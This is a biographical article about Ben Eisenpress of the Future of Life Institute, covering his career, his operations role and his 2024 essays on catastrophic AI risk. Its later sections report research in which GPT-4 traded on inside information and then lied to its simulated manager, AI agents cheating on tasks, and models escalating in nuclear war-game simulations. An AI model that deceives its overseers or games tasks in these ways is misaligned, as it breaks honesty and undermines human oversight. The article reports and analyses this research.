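# Ben Eisenpress: career and role at the Future of Life Institute

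## Education, earlier career and arrival at the Future of Life Institute

Ben Eisenpress is Director of Operations at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Readers outside FLI are most likely to know Eisenpress from *Catastrophic AI scenarios*, a 1 February 2024 article about ways advanced AI could lead to disaster. A second article from the same day describes a slower danger, in which people gradually hand control to AI. Before FLI, Eisenpress worked in economic consulting and on the business side of three technology companies.

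### The Future of Life Institute

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-founded FLI in 2014, according to *Anthony Aguirre*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a university technology-policy centre. FLI's first tax return, available through ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, lists five officers and directors: Max Tegmark as president, Meia Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, Victoria Krakovna as secretary, and Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn as directors. All five were still on the board in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives the founding year as 2015 on one page and 2014 on another, but 2014 must be right because FLI filed a tax return for that year.

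FLI's stated mission is to guide powerful new technologies so that they benefit life and do not create extreme, large-scale dangers. According to its *About us* page, volunteers coordinated by Krakovna did most of the early work. Soon after the founding, Elon Musk funded a first programme of academic grants in AI safety. FLI later drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI governance, and produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a very large donation. That year FLI began to change from a mostly volunteer group with a handful of employees into an international organisation, and in 2022 it restructured and hired more staff. Eisenpress joined during this expansion or shortly after it.

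FLI is best known for a March 2023 open letter that called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the signatories, who numbered more than 33,000 according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report*. The pause did not happen, though FLI credits the letter with starting a worldwide conversation about AI risk. Filan (2025), who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, introduced FLI as one of the oldest and most prominent organisations in its field and mentioned the letter before any of its other work.

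The Future of Life Institute (FLI) divides its work into policy, futures, communications and grantmaking, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). The policy staff try to influence legislation. In one of their main campaigns, they argued from 2021 that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems, meaning models such as GPT-3 that can do many different tasks. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed excluding these systems. France, which held the presidency in May 2022, proposed requirements for their developers, and the Act that came into force in August 2024 covers general-purpose AI. FLI, an advocacy group assessing its own influence, calls its role "instrumental". The policy staff also press for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

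The futures programme uses stories, contests and forecasts to explore where technology might lead. In 2023 it helped make *Artificial Escalation*, a short fictional film in which American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders have built AI into their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A state uses these systems to detect an attack and to order or stop the use of nuclear weapons. In the film, events move too fast for the commanders to understand. The communications staff produce a podcast and a newsletter and work with journalists. The institute's grants fund research fellowships in AI safety, studies of the effects of nuclear war, and other organisations. One grant gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for work on AI and global risks, including nuclear deterrence.

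FLI's public language about AI has hardened over time, and its website still has examples of both stages. A passage on the *Our people* page describes the way to a safer future as "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research, which might take decades. That is hard to reconcile with a letter asking for a halt. The summary of FLI's current position on the *Past volunteers* page is much blunter: FLI opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity and considers current frontier development unsafe and unaccountable.

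### Education and business career

Almost all public information about Eisenpress's education and earlier employment comes from the one-paragraph staff biography on the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Ben Eisenpress* page. Eisenpress has a B.A. in Political Economy and Economics from the University of California, Berkeley, and an MBA from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. Before FLI, Eisenpress worked as an economic consultant specializing in securities litigation and held Strategy & Operations roles at Stripe, VMware and Dell Technologies.

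Economic consultants in securities litigation, usually working as experts for one side, estimate how much investors lost because a company misled them. Their standard method is the event study. Suppose a company's share price falls 12% on the day it admits to false accounts, and the share's past behaviour implies that general market movements would have caused a 2% fall. After checking whether any other news about the company came out that day, the consultant attributes the remaining ten percentage points to the admission and uses them to estimate damages. FLI does not name the firm where Eisenpress did this work, or any case.

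The other three employers are large technology businesses. Stripe processes online payments, VMware makes software that lets one physical computer run as several virtual ones, and Dell Technologies sells computers and data storage. Strategy & Operations staff at companies like these plan budgets and targets, track results, and fix internal processes that get in the way. The label covers a wide range of work, as two Stripe job advertisements show. The team described in *Company Strategy & Operations* designs and runs what the company calls its "operating system", while the post in *Strategy and Operations Lead, Deal Pricing* belongs to a group that gives sales staff pricing and financial advice as they negotiate with customers. Neither advertisement is for a job that Eisenpress is known to have held. The first kind of work would transfer more directly to running a nonprofit, but it is unclear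 from the biography which kind is closer to what Eisenpress did.

FLI gives no dates for any of this and no reason for the move from business to a nonprofit. Résumés conventionally list jobs from latest to earliest, so the three companies may be in that order. The biography includes no AI research, government service or earlier nonprofit post.

### Existential risk before FLI

By June 2021, Eisenpress had taken a public position on extreme risks in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The account that posted it, Ben_Eisenpress, also has a notice that FLI was hiring in communications and operations, so there is little doubt that it is his.

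The comment was a reply to Max_Daniel's (2021) post *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, which compared two groups with much in common. Longtermists think that people in the far future matter a great deal, so many of them put preventing existential catastrophes first. These are events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Writers in progress studies worry more that science and economic growth are slowing down, and want to learn how to speed them up again.

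Eisenpress explained the disagreement using an economist's discount rate, the rate at which a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. At a rate of zero, a good life ten thousand years from now counts as much as one today. Eisenpress thought both groups accepted a rate of zero but differed in how long they expected civilisation to last. If it will last for millions of years, reaching a given level of wealth a few centuries sooner matters very little compared with a small reduction in the chance of losing everything. If it has only six or seven hundred years left, as the economist Tyler Cowen had suggested in a talk at Stanford, faster growth is worth some extra danger. Eisenpress doubted that most people in progress studies shared Cowen's view, but saw no other way to reconcile a zero discount rate with prioritising anything other than existential risk.

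Jason Crawford, a writer in progress studies, disagreed on several points. He hoped civilisation would last for millions or billions of years, so he did not share the short time horizon. He also gave more weight to people alive now than to people who might exist later, which amounts to rejecting the zero discount rate that Eisenpress had attributed to both sides. Finally, he objected that the rate of growth, which compounds, matters rather than a fixed number of years gained.

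Max_Daniel answered the last objection with arithmetic. Over 500 years, an economy growing 3% a year doubles about 21 times, and one growing 2% about 14 times, so the faster one ends up roughly a hundred times larger. That difference is enormous if civilisation ends then. But physical limits must end growth at such rates within thousands of years at most. Over millions of years the early gap shrinks to almost nothing, while the chance of survival matters as much as ever. This defends Eisenpress's reasoning about time well, but it is a weaker answer to another of Crawford's doubts, that more knowledge, technology and wealth might be the best protection against catastrophe. If Crawford is right, someone with a zero discount rate and a very long horizon could still put growth first, a possibility Eisenpress's comment missed.

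The exchange shows that Eisenpress already ranked existential risk above faster progress. This fits a later move to FLI, though Eisenpress did not mention changing jobs in the comment. Eisenpress remained connected to effective altruism, and in a comment linking to a 2025 strategy document praised the charity-pledge organisation Giving What We Can as an example from "our community". Eisenpress argued there that working longer hours can at best double or triple what a person achieves, whereas a more ambitious goal can multiply it by ten.

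### The date of arrival

Eisenpress very probably joined FLI in 2023. The evidence that he didn't join earlier is the staff list in FLI's report for 2022, which has nineteen names but not his. The list seems to cover everyone who worked at FLI during 2022, even though FLI published the report only on 13 October 2023, because it includes two people with the title Director of Policy, Jared Brown and Mark Brakel, and two podcast hosts, Lucas Perry and Gus Docker. If so, even someone who started in December 2022 ought to be on it.

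Eisenpress had started working at FLI by the end of December 2023. According to ProPublica's figures, FLI's tax return for that year reported paying him as Director of Operations. The 2022 return does not list him, but this is only weak evidence that he started later, because the compensation section covers only officers, directors and the best-paid employees.

The pay figures also allow a rough estimate of the starting month. Eisenpress received about two-thirds as much in 2023 as in 2024. At an unchanged salary, that would be about eight months' work, starting around the beginning of May. But Brakel and Emilia Javorsky, who directs the futures programme, were on the staff in both years and each received just under a fifth more in 2024. A similar rise for Eisenpress would move the start back to about the middle of March, close to the publication of the pause letter. A bonus, a period of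 part-time work or a larger rise would also change the result, so spring 2023 is an estimate and only the year is well supported.

There is no evidence that Eisenpress joined FLI earlier through its Operations Specialist post, one of five openings that Jones (2022) advertised in *Special Newsletter* that February. The specialist would spend about six months working out efficient operating methods for new nonprofits, and the project might then become a permanent position at FLI or elsewhere. Eisenpress's business background would have suited the post, but Eisenpress's absence from the 2022 staff list counts against this route.

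It is also unclear whether Eisenpress took over from someone. In 2022 Blake Pierson was Director of Communications, Outreach & Operations. The 2023 staff list gives Pierson the same title, with Eisenpress as Director of Operations and Ben Cumming as Communications Director. The 2024 list still includes Eisenpress and Cumming but not Pierson. FLI most likely split one broad job in two as it grew, but it has not described the change that way, and if the 2023 list also covers a whole year, Pierson and Eisenpress may not have overlapped. Eisenpress was still Director of Operations in late November 2026.

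## The work of the Director of Operations

As Director of Operations, Eisenpress manages employees who handle contracts, legal compliance and staff retreats at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as well as the person who evaluates its grants and campaigns. According to a 2023 advertisement for a chief financial officer, the Director of Operations also helps set FLI's annual budgets. Eisenpress's biography gives the title but no duties, so the best evidence about the work comes from FLI's advertisements for jobs reporting to or working alongside the Director of Operations.

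### The Operations & Grants group

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's staff page listed four groups below Anthony Aguirre, the president and chief executive: policy, futures, communications, and Operations & Grants. Eisenpress was listed first among the seven people in Operations & Grants. The other six were a grants manager, an impact evaluator, a head of finance, a people operations (human resources) lead, an executive assistant and an operations specialist. The people operations lead recruits staff and helps them do their best work, according to the institute's *Lotte Gleeson* page.

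The staff page does not show who reports to whom, but each of its four groups lists a director first and everyone else alphabetically by first name. Eisenpress is listed before Andrea Berman, the grants manager, and so very probably heads the group. That does not necessarily mean managing everyone in it. The executive assistant may work mainly for Aguirre, for example, and in 2023 FLI wanted its finance chief to report directly to the Executive Director, who was then Aguirre.

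Most of these jobs are recent. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* lists only three people with operations or grants in their titles: Eisenpress, Berman, and Blake Pierson, who also directed communications. The *Annual Report 2024* lists Eisenpress, Berman and an operations associate. Neither report lists anyone with a title in finance, human resources or evaluation, although FLI had an outside accounting firm by 2023.

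### Duties in FLI's job advertisements

Two job advertisements list the Director of Operations as the new employee's manager. The more recent is the Future of Life Institute's *Team Member, Operations*, with a deadline of 23 February 2026. The new employee would review and negotiate contracts, deal with outside law firms, and make sure FLI follows the rules for nonprofits in every country where it works. They would also plan two staff retreats a year, including the venue and catering, and might do some IT support. FLI described the operations team as small and wanted a generalist who would help wherever needed.

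Compliance work matters more at FLI than at a charity that only makes grants. American charities can lose their tax exemption if they lobby too much, and FLI's policy staff try to influence legislation, so someone has to keep track of what counts as lobbying. The advertisement lists experience with lobbying disclosures as an advantage, along with knowledge of Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the US government. Other countries have their own requirements; the German parliament's lobby register, for instance, holds FLI's accounts for 2023 to 2025.

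The other new employee would measure what FLI's work achieves. According to the Future of Life Institute's job listing *Impact Evaluator*, which had a deadline of 26 November 2025, the evaluator reports to the Director of Operations and works closely with the grants manager. One task is to assess each grant's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. Eisenpress would know this kind of reasoning from securities litigation. If FLI gives $100,000 to a research group that another funder would otherwise have supported in full, the research happens either way, and the grant does little except leave the other funder with $100,000 to spend elsewhere.

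The evaluator also studies FLI's large communications and policy campaigns, such as advertising and outreach to lawmakers. This is the closest the Director of Operations comes to the substance of FLI's policy work. The arrangement is sensible in that the person judging a policy campaign does not report to the policy director who ran it. Evaluation of grants is less independent if Berman also reports to Eisenpress, because the evaluator and the grants manager would then have the same boss. The evaluator's recommendations go to Berman and FLI's leadership, but the advertisement does not specify who acts on them.

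Blumble's *Most recent job postings at Future of Life Institute*, a page on a job board, includes an older FLI advertisement for a chief financial officer, with a deadline of 11 June 2023. The officer, who would probably work about 20 hours a week, would set annual budgets with the Executive Director and the Director of Operations. The officer and the Director of Operations would also choose software for tasks such as paying bills and tracking expenses. The officer alone would oversee investments, tax filings and the annual audit.

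It is unclear how much of this still holds, because FLI now has a Head of Finance in Operations & Grants and no chief financial officer on its staff page. The advertisement does not name the Director of Operations, though its date fits Eisenpress's probable arrival in spring 2023. A share in setting budgets is also weak evidence that Eisenpress proposed, approved or opposed any particular grant or campaign.

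### The July 2024 recruiting notice

The only known piece of everyday operations work under Eisenpress's own name is a recruiting notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. The account Ben_Eisenpress posted it on 25 July 2024 under the title "FLI is hiring across Comms and Ops", and it appears on the forum's *Job listing (open)* page. The notice advertised several remote jobs in communications and operations at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), with applications due by 4 August. Most of the text is a standard description of FLI and its best-known projects.

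One of the jobs was probably the part-time post described in the Future of Life Institute's *Content Writer and Researcher*, which had the same deadline. The writer would write blog posts about AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and other existential risks for eight to ten hours a week, at $30 to $50 an hour. Applicants had to propose three posts that would bring new visitors to FLI's website. Eisenpress had published two articles on AI risk that February.

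The notice shows that Eisenpress helped find applicants, including for jobs outside operations. It is unknown whether Eisenpress also decided which jobs to create, interviewed applicants or made the final hiring decisions.

### Growth in staff and spending

FLI has grown a great deal since Eisenpress arrived. Its annual reports list 21 staff for 2023 and 22 for 2024, while the July 2026 page lists 38. The page includes Aguirre, whom the annual reports list with the board, so the comparable increase since 2023 is from 21 to 37. FLI's general recruiting advertisement gave a full-time staff of more than 20 in 2023 and, according to Jobera's *Futureof Life* page, about 40 by June 2026. Between July 2024 and November 2025, FLI also added offices in London and Washington to its existing ones in California and Brussels.

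Most of the new staff work on policy. Judging by job titles, the policy staff grew from about nine people in 2023 to twenty in July 2026, and now includes representatives or advisers for the United Kingdom, Korea, the Middle East and the United Nations. Each new country can have its own employment and lobbying rules, which helps explain why FLI advertised for someone to focus on contracts and compliance.

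Spending rose even faster than staff numbers, and nearly all of the increase came in 2025. The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total spending | $16.3m | $17.4m | $46.2m |
| Grants to charitable organisations | $9.2m | $7.3m | $26.7m |
| Other programmes | $6.1m | $8.6m | $17.6m |
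| Management and general | $1.02m | $1.55m | $1.87m |
| Management and general, share of total | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| Management and general, share of spending other than grants | 14% | 15% | 10% |

"Management and general" is an accounting category for the costs of running an organisation as a whole, not the budget of Eisenpress's group. FLI assigns a cost to a programme when the two are directly connected, and uses its managers' estimates to divide shared costs among programmes and management. A contract that operations staff negotiate for a policy campaign could therefore count as programme spending, and part of Aguirre's pay may count as management although he is not in the operations group.

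The 2025 details show that the category is far from a departmental budget. It includes about $516,000 of FLI's $5.0 million payroll, $461,000 in legal and professional fees, $427,000 for travel and events, and smaller sums for rent, software and accounting. But another $3.9 million in legal and professional fees falls under programmes. In the audited accounts, the grants column contains only the grants themselves, so the salaries of the grants staff must be under other programmes, under management, or split between the two.

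The fall from 6% to 4% also does not show that FLI's administration became more efficient, because grants almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, and a large grant need not take much more administration than a small one. Excluding grants gives a fairer comparison, and the share still falls, from 14% to 10%. Part of that fall probably reflects marketing and communications spending, which rose from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025. A bigger advertising budget does not require many more administrators.

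The rise to 9% in 2024 came mostly from travel and events under management, which went from about $11,000 to $355,000. That growth was nearly two-thirds of the category's increase that year. The accounts don't include a reason for it. An extra staff retreat may be part of the explanation, since FLI's full staff met once a year according to its mid-2023 advertisements and twice a year by July 2024. FLI may also have started classifying the same kind of trip differently.

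A single donor, the Lightcone Foundation, provided 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025. The foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board, gave $45.2 million. FLI did no fundraising that year, so its operations staff did not have to run appeals or look after many donors. But FLI depends heavily on the next transfer, as it ended 2025 with $4.3 million in net assets, roughly a month's spending at that year's rate.

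FLI's 2024 annual report puts the year's income at about $85,000 and says the endowment covered the rest of the spending, while the audited accounts show $21.1 million in contributions. Gifts of investments worth $21.05 million account for nearly all of the difference, and the annual report apparently counts them as money from the endowment. The same adjustment reconciles the figures for 2023.

FLI also pays wages and other costs on behalf of related organisations, which then owe it the money. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,000 for such costs, while FLI owed the foundation $430,000 for consulting fees. It is unclear whether Eisenpress, the Head of Finance or an outside accountant keeps these accounts.

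### Responsibility for policy

FLI's policy staff have their own managers. Mark Brakel has directed policy throughout Eisenpress's time at FLI and is now Global Director of Policy. FLI's *Head of U.S. Policy* advertisement places that job under the Director of Policy. The *AI Safety Investigator*, who prepares FLI's ratings of AI companies' safety practices, reports to the Head of EU Policy and Research and works closely with Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI's board. Futures staff report to the director of their own programme, according to FLI's *Futures Team Member* advertisement.

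Hamza Chaudhry is responsible for AI and national security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Hamza Chaudhry* page, Chaudhry works from Washington and leads FLI's grantmaking and dealings with the federal government on this subject, which includes the use of AI in nuclear command and control, the effect of AI on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and the security of AI computing hardware. Chaudhry was a US policy specialist in FLI's 2023 staff list and had the national security title by the 2024 list.

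Anna Hehir is Head of Military AI Governance and works on the dangers that AI weapons pose to international peace and security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anna Hehir* page. In 2023 she managed FLI's programme on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Grantmaking at FLI extends beyond Operations & Grants, since Chaudhry, a policy specialist, leads it in at least one field. Berman's title suggests that she manages the grants process more generally. Eisenpress may supervise some of that process, but there is no evidence that Eisenpress chooses who receives money. Eisenpress also has no known policy portfolio. *Catastrophic AI scenarios* includes a short passage on nuclear weapons, but FLI's specialist on nuclear command and control is Chaudhry, not Eisenpress.

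## The 2024 overview of catastrophic AI risks

In *Catastrophic AI scenarios*, Eisenpress divides the dangers of advanced AI into three classes: bad actors who deliberately misuse AI, systemic risks that arise without misuse when AI is built into complex systems, and rogue AI that escapes human control. Eisenpress presents the scenarios as examples "where the danger is already visible" and says they are not a full list or necessarily the most likely risks.

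By late 2026, the warning about cyberattacks had held up best. The nuclear example had the least support when the article came out, because Eisenpress cited only a fictional film as evidence. Later research has made parts of that example more plausible.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Eisenpress begins with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who warned Congress in July 2023 that AI might help people develop biological weapons within two or three years. Eisenpress's quotation differs in wording from the testimony reported by Fox News, in which Amodei described a "substantial risk" that AI systems would by then fill in all the missing steps, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

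That period ended in July 2026. The forecast was about what AI would be able to do, so it could come true without anyone attempting an attack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available version of its strongest public model has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply for the other version. These later precautions are indirect evidence that Anthropic still takes the danger seriously, but they don't prove that the model could supply every missing step.

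Eisenpress's next example is a drug-discovery program that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 in under six hours and predicted that many would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Eisenpress discusses this study under the heading of bioweapons, but it concerned chemicals, which do not reproduce or spread from person to person as germs can. The program also only predicted toxicity, so someone would still have to make a chemical and test it to confirm the prediction.

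The article also quotes a preliminary finding from RAND, an American research organisation, that AI models can offer guidance that might help someone plan and carry out a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) reported this finding but left the practical effect of such guidance to future research. RAND finished that research in January 2024, shortly before Eisenpress's article appeared, and found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. By quoting only the earlier work, Eisenpress made the evidence look stronger than it was.

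The RAND result is not very reassuring either. RAND asked 15 groups of three people to plan one of four kinds of biological attack (Walsh, 2024). All had internet access, and for each kind of attack, one group also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. With so few groups, an unusually good or bad team could easily hide a chatbot's effect. Walsh also points out that RAND tested only planning, so it may have gone too far in concluding that language models do not increase the risk. The models of 2026 are also far more capable than the ones RAND tested.

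Eisenpress's last point about these weapons is about companies publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which lets anyone run and modify it. Eisenpress writes that researchers "found" that releasing future models' weights will spread the ability to obtain dangerous pathogens. This is a forecast, since nobody could have tested models that did not exist yet.

### Cyberattacks

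The article's evidence on cyberattacks was also fairly weak in 2024. Eisenpress cites $6.9 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His other evidence is a demonstration in which ChatGPT helped create malicious software that kept changing to avoid detection, and a US State Department statement that North Korean and other hackers had tried to use AI models. That statement does not show that the models helped them much.

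The evidence is much stronger now. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

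The test favoured the attacker because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, Eisenpress was right that AI would make advanced attacks possible for people who could not otherwise carry them out. How many people can do so depends on how well the safeguards work and when models this capable become available without them.

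### Nuclear command and control

In two sentences on the nuclear example, Eisenpress calls the integration of AI into nuclear command and control a systemic risk and refers readers to FLI's eight-minute film *Artificial Escalation*. Eisenpress's case therefore depends on whether the film's events are realistic.

The backstory to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* describes these events minute by minute. In 2032, American and Chinese commanders both rely on AI systems that combine data from many sensors and recommend responses. A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace, and Taiwan shoots it down. China responds by testing an AI hacking tool on Taiwan's network. The tool accidentally gets into American nuclear command systems, and the Americans raise their alert level.

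From here the machines mostly react to each other:

- A Chinese monitoring system notices the American alert and raises China's own.
- An American system notices that change and readies missile defences, which it can do without anyone's approval.
- The Chinese system assumes that the United States would ready its missile defences early in a surprise attack. This is wrong, but the system starts protecting and moving China's missiles.
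- The American system detects the missile preparations and treats them as a serious warning.

These four steps take less than half a minute. Each side thinks it is taking a precaution, but the other side's AI interprets it as a threat. People are still involved, but they mostly accept what the systems recommend. When the American AI recommends DEFCON 2, one step below the highest state of readiness, officers treat this almost as an order. China launches its nuclear missiles about an hour and a half after the drone went off course.

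Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told TIME that the film was meant to show AI driving escalation faster than people can assess events, signal their intentions and calm the situation. According to FLI's *Artificial Escalation* page, commanders with only a moment to think are also more likely to accept a computer's judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The war in the film has other causes besides AI. China has a launch-on-warning policy, which means it fires when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Taiwan has American cruise missiles that could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and the two sides have no reliable way to talk to each other. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the same AI systems might have caused a scare rather than a war. The film shows how AI could speed up a crisis, but it is not evidence of how likely that is.

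#### Possible benefits

Some uses of AI could make nuclear weapons safer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues for judging each use separately. Hardly anyone would object to AI that predicts when a missile part will fail, and no serious proposal would let AI decide to launch. The difficult cases are in between, such as AI that might resolve conflicting warning signals more quickly or flag people who should not have access to nuclear weapons.

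In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, also sees possible benefits, including better early warning and better checks on whether countries are keeping arms-control agreements. But he thinks the risks of much shorter decision times, or of less human involvement in launch decisions, probably outweigh them.

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten minutes to confirm the warning. An AI system that confirms it in two minutes gives the leader eight more minutes to think. Commanders in the film lose this advantage because their AI systems also act on what they detect, and every action sets off a new warning on the other side. This suggests that automatic responses are more dangerous than fast analysis. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball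 (2026) proposes talks on "firebreaks", automatic limits that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

Fast analysis is still dangerous if it is wrong. Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same data as a real attack, so an AI system that relied only on sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the false alarm.

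#### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and it would not have prevented the war in the film *Artificial Escalation*, because nothing in that story requires a machine to give the launch order. Lin describes an extreme case in which AI handles everything from the first sensor reading to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would technically still be in charge, but would have no other information to base the decision on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' essay *Artificial Escalation* (2023), published alongside the film, makes the similar point that people could willingly hand over control while believing they still have it.

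The United States and China went somewhat further in September 2026, when they agreed after a summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is a sensible response to the danger in the film, where neither side can reach the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

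Bessent's version covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but being "involved" is a weak requirement that the film's officers would meet. Kimball had complained in September that governments had no agreed definition of keeping a human in the loop and no way to enforce it. Lin doubts that countries could ever verify limits on military AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running.

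#### How far integration has gone

Eisenpress's description of a danger that was "already visible" did not fit nuclear command and control well in 2024. Even in September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Kimball wrote a year later that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do this, but he did not name a particular system.

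Shanahan was more worried about indirect effects, which he considered all but certain. Intelligence analysts might use AI to interpret satellite images or summarise reports, and their conclusions might reach a president who does not know that AI was involved. AI could also increase the danger without being connected to nuclear command. Shanahan and Lin both discuss sensors that use AI to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A country relies on these submarines to strike back after an attack, so if its rival could locate them, either side might be more tempted to strike first. Eisenpress does not mention this possibility.

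### AI models in nuclear war games

Researchers have since tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players moved at the same time, each announcing an intended action and then privately choosing what to do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

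The best-known result, which is in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is that both sides made nuclear threats or took steps such as raising alert levels in 95% of the games. This does not mean both sides used nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
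|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic strikes hit targets such as an enemy's homeland. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from simulated accidents, although the model had already chosen very aggressive actions. None of the models made a minimal concession, even when losing.

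GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of games without one. This doesn't clearly support the film's point about time pressure, because the film's commanders have too little time to understand what is happening. Payne's deadline was the turn on which the game ended, so a losing model had a reason to gamble before then.

Models showed much more restraint in a later experiment. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among fixed responses to short written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

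The results differ partly because of what the researchers counted. Payne counted any game in which nuclear weapons were used at least once, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using them on each turn, it would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the setting probably mattered too. A model facing an opponent that keeps escalating may act differently from one answering a single question.

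Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these models as advisers, since the advice could change from one run to the next.

Neither experiment involved a real command system. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that chatbots were already helping human strategists. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the indirect influence that worries Shanahan than to machines launching missiles. They also give some support to Eisenpress's general concern about AI in nuclear decisions, which in 2024 was based only on the film.

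### Rogue AI

Eisenpress's discussion of rogue AI relies on an experiment with GPT-4 by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Members of a British government taskforce demonstrated the experiment at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

The researchers set up GPT-4 as a stock trader at an imaginary company. Staff told it that a surprise merger was about to be announced, and that trading on this information would be illegal. GPT-4 obeyed at first, but as the pressure to make a profit increased, it bought the shares, reasoning that the risk of not acting seemed greater than the risk of insider trading, as ForexLive (2023) reported. When its simulated manager asked about the trade, GPT-4 denied having used the inside information.

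This was good evidence that a model could break a clear rule and then lie about it. But the company and the merger were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately created the pressure. A demonstration like this cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

The insider trading case is also a weak example of rogue AI. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) reports that GPT-4 took the risk to help the company. The model did not try to gain power for itself or prevent anyone from shutting it down. An employee who did the same would be dishonest, but people would not say the company had lost control of its staff.

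Eisenpress acknowledged that the experiment was only a proof of concept, but predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before deceptive AI caused harm in the real world. More recent models still behave dishonestly in tests. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan reported that AI agents cheated on tasks at rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These test results make the prediction more plausible, but do not show that anyone was harmed.

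The prediction is hard to check because it has no deadline, and because an AI system that gives a false answer may have made a mistake. In the trading experiment, the researchers knew what information GPT-4 had and could read its reasoning. To confirm Eisenpress's prediction, investigators would need similar evidence from a real incident, and evidence that the deception caused the harm.

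## The 2024 argument that AI could take power gradually

In *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024), Eisenpress argues that people could lose control of the world to AI through many small decisions to delegate, with no single moment of takeover. The article came out on the same day as the overview that sorts AI dangers into misuse, systemic risk and rogue AI. It combines the last two. In this scenario, competition makes people hand decisions to AI systems, which then seek more power.

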